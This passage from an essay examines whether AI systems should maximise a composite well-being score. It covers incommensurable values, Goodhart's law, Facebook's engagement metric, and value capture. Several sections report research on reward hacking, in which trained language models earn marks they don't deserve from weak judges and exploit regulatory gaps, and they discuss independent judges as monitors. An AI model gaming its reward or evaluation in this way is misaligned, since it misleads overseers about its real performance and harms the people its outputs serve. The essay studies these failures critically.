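The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a thought experiment to separate missing weights from the other two problems. Even if all experts in ethics agreed, with complete certainty, about which values matter and how to combine them, they could still agree that no single set of precise weights is correct.

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure and that some conflicts between them can't be resolved without a real loss. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this view to AI and concludes that developers are mistaken to look for better ways to weight values, because "there is no right weighting to know".

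The existence of many values is not enough to establish that conclusion. People easily compare very different things, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, to use Wang's example. Wang therefore treats incommensurability as a relation between options. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Health and income might have no exact rate of exchange, but a dollar a year is still obviously not worth ten years of life. A score could therefore rank many pairs of policies correctly even if Berlin was right, and mislead only where neither policy is clearly better.

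A sense of loss after a choice is weak evidence that the values involved can't share one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher James Griffin, in which someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate but still clearly prefer the vanilla.

### Goods that people refuse to price

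Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what makes somebody capable of it. In his view, people who take the money have chosen a different kind of life, perhaps a fulfilling one, in which this kind of companionship is not available. They are not acting against reason, as they would be if companionship were worth more than money. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on social conventions such as marriage. She may be right, but people do live by those conventions. Ruan and colleagues propose a weighted sum for flourishing that includes relational and financial well-being, so it would set a rate for the exchange that Raz's spouses refuse to consider.

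Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion from the different ways in which people value things. Suppose the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. Anderson observes that people ask what they owe to their mother and what they owe to their friend, and do not compare the total value of each. Where such a comparison would serve no practical purpose, she thinks there is no truth about which is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes do need the comparison. Her reply is convincing for governments, since a health ministry that has to divide a budget between hospices and vaccines can't avoid comparing them. Even so, the ministry could begin by asking what it owes to dying people and to infants, and this might partly settle how to divide the budget.

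Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, argued against measuring a whole economy in a single unit. In 1919 he ran the planning office of a short-lived revolutionary government in Bavaria. He thought planners should not reduce their plans to money, or to hours of labour, the unit other socialists favoured. In his example from 1928, planners must choose between burning more coal and demanding more work from people. Engineers can calculate how much coal and labour each plan needs, but the choice also depends on whether water or solar power will replace coal, and on how much the planners fear that later generations will freeze. Neurath wanted statisticians to describe several complete plans in physical terms, and the public's representatives to compare them as wholes and choose one.

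The economist Ludwig von Mises had attacked this approach in 1920. He argued that without market prices, planners could not tell whether a project used up more than it produced. His argument was strong for goods like steel and timber, because an economy involves millions of choices among such goods, too many for any assembly to vote on. But Mises accepted that the accounts for a waterworks leave out the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, and that people have to judge this directly. The designer of a composite score is in a worse position than an accountant using market prices, because those prices come from trades people have made, and nobody trades waterfalls for years of schooling.

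### The small-improvement argument

These examples suggest that some things have no common scale, but a defender of scores could answer that the things are simply equal in value, or nearly so. Philosophers have an argument against this answer, which Raz illustrated with careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses a lawyer and a philosopher. Fill in the details of the two careers so that the following judgements seem right:

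1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.

If the two careers were exactly equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so adding $1,000 to one would make it the better choice. It doesn't, so the careers are not equal, even though neither is better.

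No score can reproduce all three judgements. If both careers score 0.700, the raise lifts the legal career to perhaps 0.701, which ranks it above the other. If their scores differ, one career already ranks above the other before the raise.

One objection is that one of the careers may really be better, and people who don't know enough about them mistake their own uncertainty for a fact about value. Chang answers with an example. You have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to say what you could be ignorant of here, because the question is only how the drinks taste to you. The example is a good reason to think that such pairs exist, but a weaker reason to think that careers or public policies are among them, since nobody can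 sample two lives the way they sample two drinks.

Another objection is that "better" is a vague word. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. In the same way, it might be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. The philosopher John Broome defends a view like this. Whether hard comparisons are vague or incommensurable matters to philosophers, but it makes little difference to someone designing a score, because in either case no hidden fact makes $1,667 the right price of a year of life rather than $1,700.

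The most serious challenge comes from choices that involve risk. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) consider a coin toss that decides what lives two people, here called Dana and Eli, will lead. The example assumes that life as an artist and life as a banker are incommensurable, and that an extra $1,000 for the artist doesn't change this.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Dana is an artist, Eli a banker | Dana is a banker, Eli an artist |
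| Second gamble | Both are artists with an extra $1,000 | Both are bankers |

The second gamble looks better for Dana. Both gambles give her an even chance of each career, but only the second gives her the $1,000 if she becomes an artist. The same is true for Eli. If the second gamble is better for both of them and affects nobody else, it should be better overall.

The first gamble always produces one artist and one banker, while the second produces either two slightly richer artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incommensurable, neither of the second gamble's results is better than one artist and one banker. So the second gamble is supposed to be better even though it cannot lead to a better result.

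Tarsney and colleagues conclude that incommensurability is probably an illusion. They acknowledge that one can avoid this conclusion by accepting that one gamble can be better than another even if none of its possible results is. That sounds odd, but Dana and Eli would both have a reason to choose the second gamble, because it improves the odds for each of them. Someone who finds the judgements about careers convincing could reasonably accept the oddity.

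### Parity

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that such options cannot be compared. She thinks people have overlooked a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Two options are on a par when people can compare them but none of those three relations holds.

Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a small improvement in one wouldn't make him more creative than the other, so they aren't equal. She then imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is comparable to Mozart because Mozart is clearly more creative. She imagines Talentlessi improving in tiny steps, one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that any one of these steps could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable,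 and since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument resembles an ancient puzzle. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, but removing them all does. If "comparable" is a vague word, as "heap" is, tiny steps can add up to a change that no single step makes. Chang has argued that the word isn't vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

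The dispute matters in practice because Chang believes that parity changes what a decision-maker may do. *Human in the Loop!* (2024) argues that when options are incomparable, or when it is vague or uncertain which is better, nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong to toss a coin. When they are on a par, she thinks a coin should never settle the choice unless there is an outside reason to use one, such as lack of time. This seems too strict. Her examples of hard choices in a February 2025 talk in Oxford included cereal or a doughnut for breakfast, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. Few people would object to tossing a coin for that, even with plenty of time to decide. Her view is more persuasive for another of her examples, whether to have children.

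In the talk, Chang argued that people can respond to a hard choice by committing or by drifting. Somebody who commits to a life with Harry puts themselves behind that choice and, in her view, makes Harry the best partner for them, which he wasn't before. If they drift into living with him instead, they have still chosen him, but he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. An AI system might predict perfectly which commitment a person would make, but Chang thinks the prediction can't replace the commitment, because the extra value doesn't exist until the person commits.

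She therefore wants AI systems to return hard choices to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year, government-funded project to build simple prototypes. A hiring system would rank most candidates itself and flag pairs that are on a par. The hiring committee would then discuss what it values most in the case and decide, and the system would take this into account when ranking later candidates.

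Commitment makes more sense for personal choices than for public ones, because the person who commits to Harry is the one who lives with him. If Birch's councillors commit to income over health, residents with weak lungs live with the result, and it's hard to see how the councillors' commitment could make the plant better for them. There may still be good reasons to return the decision to the council, but they would concern who has the authority to make it.

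### Whether consistent decisions reveal a scale

Fleurbaey's argument about dashboards is that consistent decisions imply a ranking that a number can represent. It is also a reply to people who reject a common scale. A long record of an official's approvals and refusals would show roughly how much income it took to offset a year of life, even though the official may say that health and income have no common measure.

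Suppose an official can rank any two of ten projects, with ties allowed, and the rankings never form a circle. If each project gets one point for itself and one for every other project ranked equal to or below it, the points reproduce the official's ranking exactly. But they record only the order, which squaring every score would preserve, so they don't show that health and income share a unit.

The procedure works only if the official can rank any two projects, an assumption economists call completeness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. The small-improvement argument challenges completeness, and Fleurbaey's reply can't refute that argument because the reply assumes completeness. An official could be consistent about the pairs he ranks and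 leave the rest unranked.

Fleurbaey also appeals to a result that he credits to the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. He writes that any approach that counts a gain for one person as a gain for society must rely on a ranking of how well off everybody is, and that a social welfare function only represents that ranking. Here too, a single number can represent the ranking only if the ranking is complete. A government could approve every change that helps somebody and harms nobody, and have no view about other changes. It would meet his condition, but no single number could represent its views, because scoring options with one number ranks every pair of options.

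*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) states the practical argument for completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". The council will approve the plant or refuse it, whether or not the values at stake are incommensurable. But the same paper distinguishes a theory of what people want from a theory of consistent choice, and this argument supports only the second. Wang gives the example of somebody who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. They may have preferred Lisbon, found neither city better and picked one, or decided after more thought to prefer it. An observer who sees only the booking can't tell which. Similarly, if the council approves the plant, we can infer only that $2,000 was enough on that day.

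People's choices can also change for trivial reasons. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between conflicting values, such as honesty and equity, in ten scenarios. Some of them changed their answer when the order changed. The paper treats these people as nearly indifferent between the two values, but they might equally have found the values incommensurable and picked one, which would produce the same behaviour. Among the people whose answers stayed the same, majorities ranged from 52 to 74 percent. Where leading AI models agreed with the human majority, 87 to 99 percent of their consistent answers were on that side, so a system's consistent answer is poor evidence that people have a firm view.

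Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people whose own priorities conflict, such as someone choosing between saving a thousand strangers and saving their mother. Forcing a choice hides the conflict and may produce an arbitrary answer. It also discards useful information. In their simulations, the system often learned people's preferences from considerably fewer questions when they could say they were undecided.

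Fleurbaey's reply also depends on what the official is ranking. Suppose Birch's council accepts the first polluting plant and refuses an identical second one, because the town has already borne its share. The council contradicts itself if it is judging one plant at a time, but not if it is ranking whole patterns of development across the region. A number could represent that ranking, but nobody could use it to judge a plant without knowing what had happened everywhere else. Flanigan and Si show that a system that learns from isolated comparisons can completely miss this kind of concern for proportionality.

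There is still a good reason to want a nearly complete ranking, which is that without one, a series of seemingly permissible choices can leave people worse off. Suppose a town swaps its planned clinic for a school, then a year later swaps the school for a clinic slightly smaller than the first. If it finds the school incommensurable with both clinics, each step seems permissible, but the town ends up with a worse clinic than it started with. Broome answers that when the town gave up the better clinic for the school, it in effect also chose the school over every worse clinic, and it should stick to that choice unless it is willing to disown the earlier decision. The town can therefore protect itself by remembering what it has decided, without ranking everything in advance.

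As these precedents build up, the town's record will look more like the ranking Fleurbaey describes. But the ranking comes from the decisions, and the same town could have ended up with a different one if the cases had arrived in a different order. *Practical Reason in Economics* (Crespo and Edo, 2010) makes a related point about the Human Development Index. People can sensibly judge that one country needs higher incomes more than better schooling today, but that judgement can't justify applying the same priorities to every country at all times.

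### What a machine should do

If the councillors merely disagree, an AI system working for them needs a rule for combining their views. If they don't know the right price, the system can gather evidence until waiting longer would do more harm than a mistake. If Tarsney and colleagues are right that any option is better than, worse than or equal to any other, the system can toss a coin between equal options. In all these cases, a single number is at least the right kind of thing for the system to maximise, even if it is hard to find.

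If there are no right weights, the system first has to detect that, and a weighted sum alone can't do so because it always produces a winner or a tie. Wang suggests giving the system several acceptable sets of weights and having it treat a choice as hard when they give different answers. If the acceptable prices for a year of life ran from $1,000 to $5,000, the system would refuse a plant that offered $500 and accept one that offered $10,000. It would treat an offer of $2,000 as a hard choice, and also one of $2,100, as the small-improvement argument requires. Somebody would still have to set the limits of the acceptable range.

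Once the system has found a hard choice, Chang would send it to a person. This is reasonable for Birch's plant, since a council can take weeks to decide. It wouldn't work for a self-driving car, which has to balance safety against progress many times a second. Even when decisions can wait, there can be too many for people to consider carefully. A benefits agency that decided 100,000 claims a week and flagged 2 percent of them would send its officials 2,000 hard choices every week, and tired officials might approve whatever appeared first on the screen.

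People can also settle hard choices by choosing a rule instead of deciding each case. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but a liver can deteriorate on the way. The researchers identified the policies that no other policy beat on every count and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, a computer can rank the patients for each liver in moments, but it applies the same trade-off to every patient, including those whose cases the policymakers would have wanted to treat differently.

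The system could also choose at random. Neurath defended drawing lots as early as 1913, and criticised people who insist on finding a decisive reason when none remains. If Alder and Birch had equally serious but very different needs, awarding the grant by public lottery might be more honest than choosing between them by the third decimal place of a score. A lottery would be much harder to defend for the plant, because residents would want somebody to answer for the lost year of life.

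Wang also considers an AI system that resolves a hard choice as people sometimes do, by reconsidering what it cares about. No current system can do this as freely as a person can. Such a system would not have to wait for an official or toss a coin, but it might come to pursue goals its users never wanted, and Wang is unsure whether the benefit would be worth that risk.

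## What happens when an AI system maximises the score

Suppose Birch's residents agreed on what their score should count, how much weight each part should have and how much priority the worse off should get. An AI system that maximised the score could still make their lives worse, because a score that describes a town well may stop doing so once somebody tries hard to raise it.

This problem is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody tries to use them for control. People more often quote a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

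### Four ways a proxy fails

The simplest mechanism is that choosing the highest score favours options whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose Birch's system predicts how far each of several hundred policies would raise well-being, and picks the policy with the highest prediction. That policy is probably good, but its predicted gain is probably too high. If true effects and prediction errors vary equally and both follow a bell curve around zero, policies with a predicted gain of 6 points will bring an average gain of only 3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as the easiest to counter, because a statistician who knows the typical size of the errors can discount the predictions.

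Discounting the score works much less well when a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if huge errors are more common than huge true gains, then among the options with the very highest scores, a higher score can go with a worse result. A more powerful system can search more options, so it is more likely to find these high-scoring ones.

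A system can also push a town outside the range in which the proxy worked. In the region's data, towns where people work longer hours might have higher incomes and equally good health, but only because nobody in the data works more than 45 hours a week. A system that raised the average to 70 would be relying on a pattern that no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a flawed measure can pass every ordinary check. A text generator writes a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent and a bad one 2 percent. The measure of answer quality correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but ranks the bad answer above both. Checks are unlikely to reveal the error while the bad answer is rare, but training the generator to score well on the measure makes that answer common.

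In other cases the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Ruan and colleagues propose measuring spiritual well-being partly by participation in religious or contemplative practices. People who find life meaningful may well attend more services, but a system that paid residents to attend would raise the indicator without necessarily making anyone's life more meaningful.

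The last mechanism is deliberate gaming. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Under Campbell's law, the more a social indicator influences decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". A clinic in Birch whose budget depended on its patients' survival could turn away the sickest.

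An AI system might game its own score too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models of the time too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained for reward in regulated settings can learn to exploit gaps in the regulations without being told to. This weakens the argument that a score can safely leave out things that laws protect.

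### When the score leaves something out

Better indicators would help against most of these mechanisms, but not if the score already measured everything it covered perfectly and left out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case with a mathematical model.

In one model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so once a society is using all of them, more of one attribute means less of another. The AI system pursues only a proxy, a formula that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. Given enough time, it raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

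Suppose that Birch's residents care equally about income, health and friendship, so that their well-being is the sum of the three. Raising an attribute from 0 to level s takes s² units of the town's time and money, and the town has 162 units. Each point therefore takes more units than the last, with one unit needed to go from 0 to 1 and 17 to go from 8 to 9. The score adds income and health and leaves out friendship.

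| | Income | Health | Friendship | Score | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Early | 7 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Later | 8 | 8 | 5.8 | 16 | 21.8 |
| Highest possible score | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, and well-being rises from 20 to 22. The system then gives up 8 points of friendship to gain 4 points of income and health. The score rises throughout, so anyone watching only the score would see no reason to stop.

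Friendship ends at zero because the system could turn any that remained into a little more income or health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem gives conditions under which well-being eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing any attribute further and further eventually becomes impossible or requires giving up more than it gains, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

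The harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. In the example, friendship can't fall below zero, so Birch ends up only 2 points worse off than it started. If the town had begun with 3 points of each attribute, maximising the score would have doubled its well-being from 9 to 18, even with no friendship left. If friendship could fall below zero, with neighbours becoming violent enemies, the loss could be far larger.

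The model also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, but in reality they often support each other. If lonely people die younger, a system that maximised income and health would protect friendship as long as more of it made people healthier. The omitted goods at greatest risk are those that contribute little to anything included in the score, such as the comfort of caged hens.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the milder prediction that an AI system will put too little effort into the dimensions its evaluation misses, though it may still put in some. They assume that the system responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designers want. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer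 can measure.

Evaluation will probably miss a larger share of quality as AI systems gain tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of those pairs creates new aspects of quality to check, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that anyone checks falls towards zero. A system that ran a government would have many tools, from tax rates to bus timetables.

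### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two kinds of remedy work in their model, though they did not test them on real systems. One is to make the system leave omitted attributes as they are. With friendship fixed at 10, Birch's system could raise income and health to about 5.6 each, for a total well-being of 21.1. Every gain in the score would then be a gain in well-being. But the system would have to avoid changing many things that nobody had listed for it.

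The other remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes that currently add most to well-being for the resources they use. In the example, these are whichever attributes are lowest. The residents would begin with income and health, and add friendship once it had fallen below the others. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes, doesn't interfere with the revisions and doesn't change the world much between them. If the system might waste what it takes, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

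Combining the two remedies gives the best result. At each revision, people give the system two attributes to change, the one that currently adds most for its cost and the one that adds least, and the system keeps the others fixed. Birch would end with about 7.3 points of each attribute and a total of 22.

The people who revise the proxy need to see whether friendship is increasing or declining and know how much it matters. This is hard, since designers often leave something out precisely because they can't measure it.

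### Checklists as rewards

AI developers face a version of Birch's problem whenever they train a model to raise a reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested this in an artificial set-up, with one fixed reward model standing in for human judges and another serving as the proxy. As training to raise the proxy's score continued, the score given by the stand-in rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

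A flawed proxy doesn't always cause this decline. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so maximising it does no harm. Other flawed proxies can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline or a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that training finds.

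Rewards have since become much more like composite scores. For questions without a simple right answer, many researchers now use a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. An AI judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted sum. Recent work on rubrics is therefore some of the best evidence of what happens when a capable optimiser maximises a weighted sum.

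Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to maximise rubric scores on medical and science questions. With a weak judge, the main medical model increasingly got marks it didn't deserve. Near the start of training, three stronger judges unanimously rejected the credit for 39 percent of the criteria the model had newly been marked as meeting, and this rose to 65 percent. When a better judge marked the answers during training, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

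Better judging reduced the damage, but the checklist still left things out. Strong judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86 percent of questions, while those without it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much more long-winded. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. About 90 percent of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9 percent for avoiding mistakes or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains the result, although they didn't test this by changing the weights.

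*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did change the weights, along with several other things. The study trained small models on medical questions, and an AI judge scored their answers out of 100 on two measures. Coverage is based on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is based on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

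| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. Under a sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as correctly judging how urgent the case is, and it is far easier to produce. Critics of the old Human Development Index also complained that a sum lets a gain in one place hide a failure in another.

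Changing the weights made no difference. Grouping the criteria helped, because an answer then earned a group's marks only if it met every criterion in the group. But even the best version recovered only about 11 of the 28 lost points. The paper attributes the remaining gap to marks still being added across groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version with all the criteria in one group did no better.

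The damage also depended on the subject. In a comparison across subjects, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine but raised it by 16 in writing, and the paper does not establish why. Both studies rely on AI judges, and neither followed real patients. They still show that a score can rise while what it was meant to measure gets worse, even when the criteria are sensible and the marking is good.

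### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook used a composite score to arrange what nearly three billion people saw. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, each user's personalised stream of posts, would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Internal documents later showed another motive. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that users had been commenting, liking and resharing less, and that Facebook quickly drew up the plan in December 2017.

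The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give the points from internal documents:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these multipliers, a post with 100 significant comments scored the same as one with 3,000 likes, even if the comments were insults.

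Part of the plan worked. As Zuckerberg had predicted, people spent less time on the platform. The fall in comments slowed, and users found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in the summer of 2018 Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the system rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed article about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in changing the formula, but Facebook's data scientists reached similar conclusions, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

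Political parties adapted too. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80 percent because of the change. This was deliberate gaming, but MSI also gave points for comments whether people wrote them because they cared about a friend's news or because a stranger had made them angry.

Facebook changed its formula slowly. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. According to Reason, the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Facebook dropped a proposal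 to cut the weight that year, then cut the weight to one and a half likes in 2020. It later set the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

Other parts of the formula probably mattered more than the angry emoji, which became the best-known part of the story. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that "love" had the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. A significant comment earned six times as many points as either. Hagey and Horwitz describe a fix that went further than adjusting emojis. The formula boosted posts that were predicted to attract comments or shares as they passed down long chains of reshares. Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content.

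Staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, more than three years after introducing the score, Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change caused the world's divisions, and noted that some had been growing for decades. That is fair, and the documents don't establish how much of the anger would have existed without the change. But they show that Facebook chose a measure in the name of well-being, learned that it was doing harm, and then judged a fix by its effect on the same measure.

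### When people adopt the score as their own goal

Perhaps Zuckerberg already wanted more engagement, and MSI was a convenient way to get it. But people who start with better aims can also end up pursuing a number. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". Someone starts with rich and subtle values, an institution or an app offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the person comes to base their decisions on that instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier, then walk on an injured foot to reach 10,000 steps.

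In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen asks why keeping score is so enjoyable in games and so often deadening at work or school. Players choose a game and adopt its goal while they play. When it ends, they can drop the goal and ask whether the game was worth playing. A grade or a performance target is much harder to step away from, because other people use it to make decisions about you.

Adopting a number can be useful. A step counter gets some inactive people walking, and a shared target can help people in a health service cooperate. The number becomes harmful when people can no longer tell that it has stopped serving its purpose.

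Value capture differs from Goodhart's law and is in one way worse. In the earlier example, Birch's score rises while friendship disappears, but residents who still care about friendship can complain. If years of headlines about the score had led them to think of a good town as one with high incomes and long lives, fewer would complain. Surveys would then show more support for the score's weights, and a designer could mistake this for evidence that the weights had been right from the start. Revising the proxy would fail, because it depends on people who still know what the proxy leaves out.

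### When a broad score does less harm

Ruan and colleagues could reply that a broad measure of flourishing leaves out less than the profit or engagement that AI systems already maximise. The Birch example supports this reply. A system that maximised income alone would reduce health and friendship to zero and leave the town with a well-being of 12.7. Adding health to the score would raise the town's well-being to 18.

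But doing nothing would have left Birch at 20. The argument from breadth is therefore good when a company already has a system that maximises profit and could give it a broader goal, but weaker when a government is deciding whether to hand over decisions that officials now make by considering more than a score. A broader score can also still use bad indicators. If Birch added friendship to its score and measured it by the number of messages people sent, the system could raise the score by filling their phones with messages.

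Floors can help a great deal. If Birch's system had to keep friendship at 6 or above, maximising income and health would bring well-being to 21.9, almost the best possible result. Setting a floor also takes less knowledge than setting a weight, because the designers only need to know what level of friendship is dangerously low. They still have to think of including friendship and find a way to measure it. The all-or-nothing groups in the medical study worked a little like floors, but recovered only part of the loss.

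Frequent revision has a similar record. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another approach, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step so the checklist varies during training. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria missing from the original checklist.

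People also have to revise the score before the system does too much harm. Facebook's surveys showed problems within months, but the company took about two years to make its first partial fix to the boost for reshared posts. A faster system could do far more harm in that time, and some harm is permanent. Birch would still have no groundwater even if it changed its score the day the wells ran dry.

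A fall in measured flourishing could give early warning that an AI system is going wrong, as Ruan and colleagues suggest, but only if the system isn't also maximising that measure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with weak judges, the training score gave no sign that training should stop, even after the stronger judges' scores had begun to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge from a different family of models to grade the same answers every 20 training steps. The second judge's marks don't affect the reward, so a growing gap between the two sets of marks shows that the model is learning to get higher marks from the first judge rather than to give better answers.

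Birch could do something similar with a regular survey of its residents, kept out of the system's objective. The survey would have to ask about more than income and health, and the council would have to act on the results even while the score was rising. With minimum levels for what residents can't do without, and a system slow enough for the council to correct before the harm became permanent, a broad score could be a real improvement on profit. If the council refused any correction that lowered the score, as Zuckerberg reportedly did with MSI, the survey would record the harm but not prevent it.

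## How a political choice comes to look like a technical one

Birch's council might refuse to correct its score because, after a few years, nobody on the council remembers that the score contains choices.

The score's technical annex lists the weight on health as a symbol with the value 0.5, but doesn't say that this value sets how much money makes up for a shorter life. The next year a new team keeps 0.5, because changing it would make the two years' scores hard to compare. The mayor quotes Birch's score of 0.60 in a speech, a newspaper quotes the mayor, and a bank puts the figure in a loan document. Then a resident with weak lungs tells a hearing about the polluting plant that $1,667 is too little for a year of life. Her objection is moral, but an official will consider only a statistical one, and asks which weight she would prefer, what study supports it and whether the ranking would stay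 the same.

A value judgement became a parameter and then a default, and people cited the result until it seemed like a fact about the town. This happened without anyone lying or hiding anything. If an AI system ran Birch, the weight would be stored in its configuration, and the official could truthfully tell the resident that the system had recommended the plant.

### Why officials want numbers

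In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt rigid numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust them. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and the Corps at first had a lot of freedom in estimating both. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies then attacked its projects, so it needed figures it could defend, and cost-benefit analysis came to follow uniform rules. France's state engineers made similar calculations but relied more on their own judgement, because they belonged to an elite that few outsiders could challenge.

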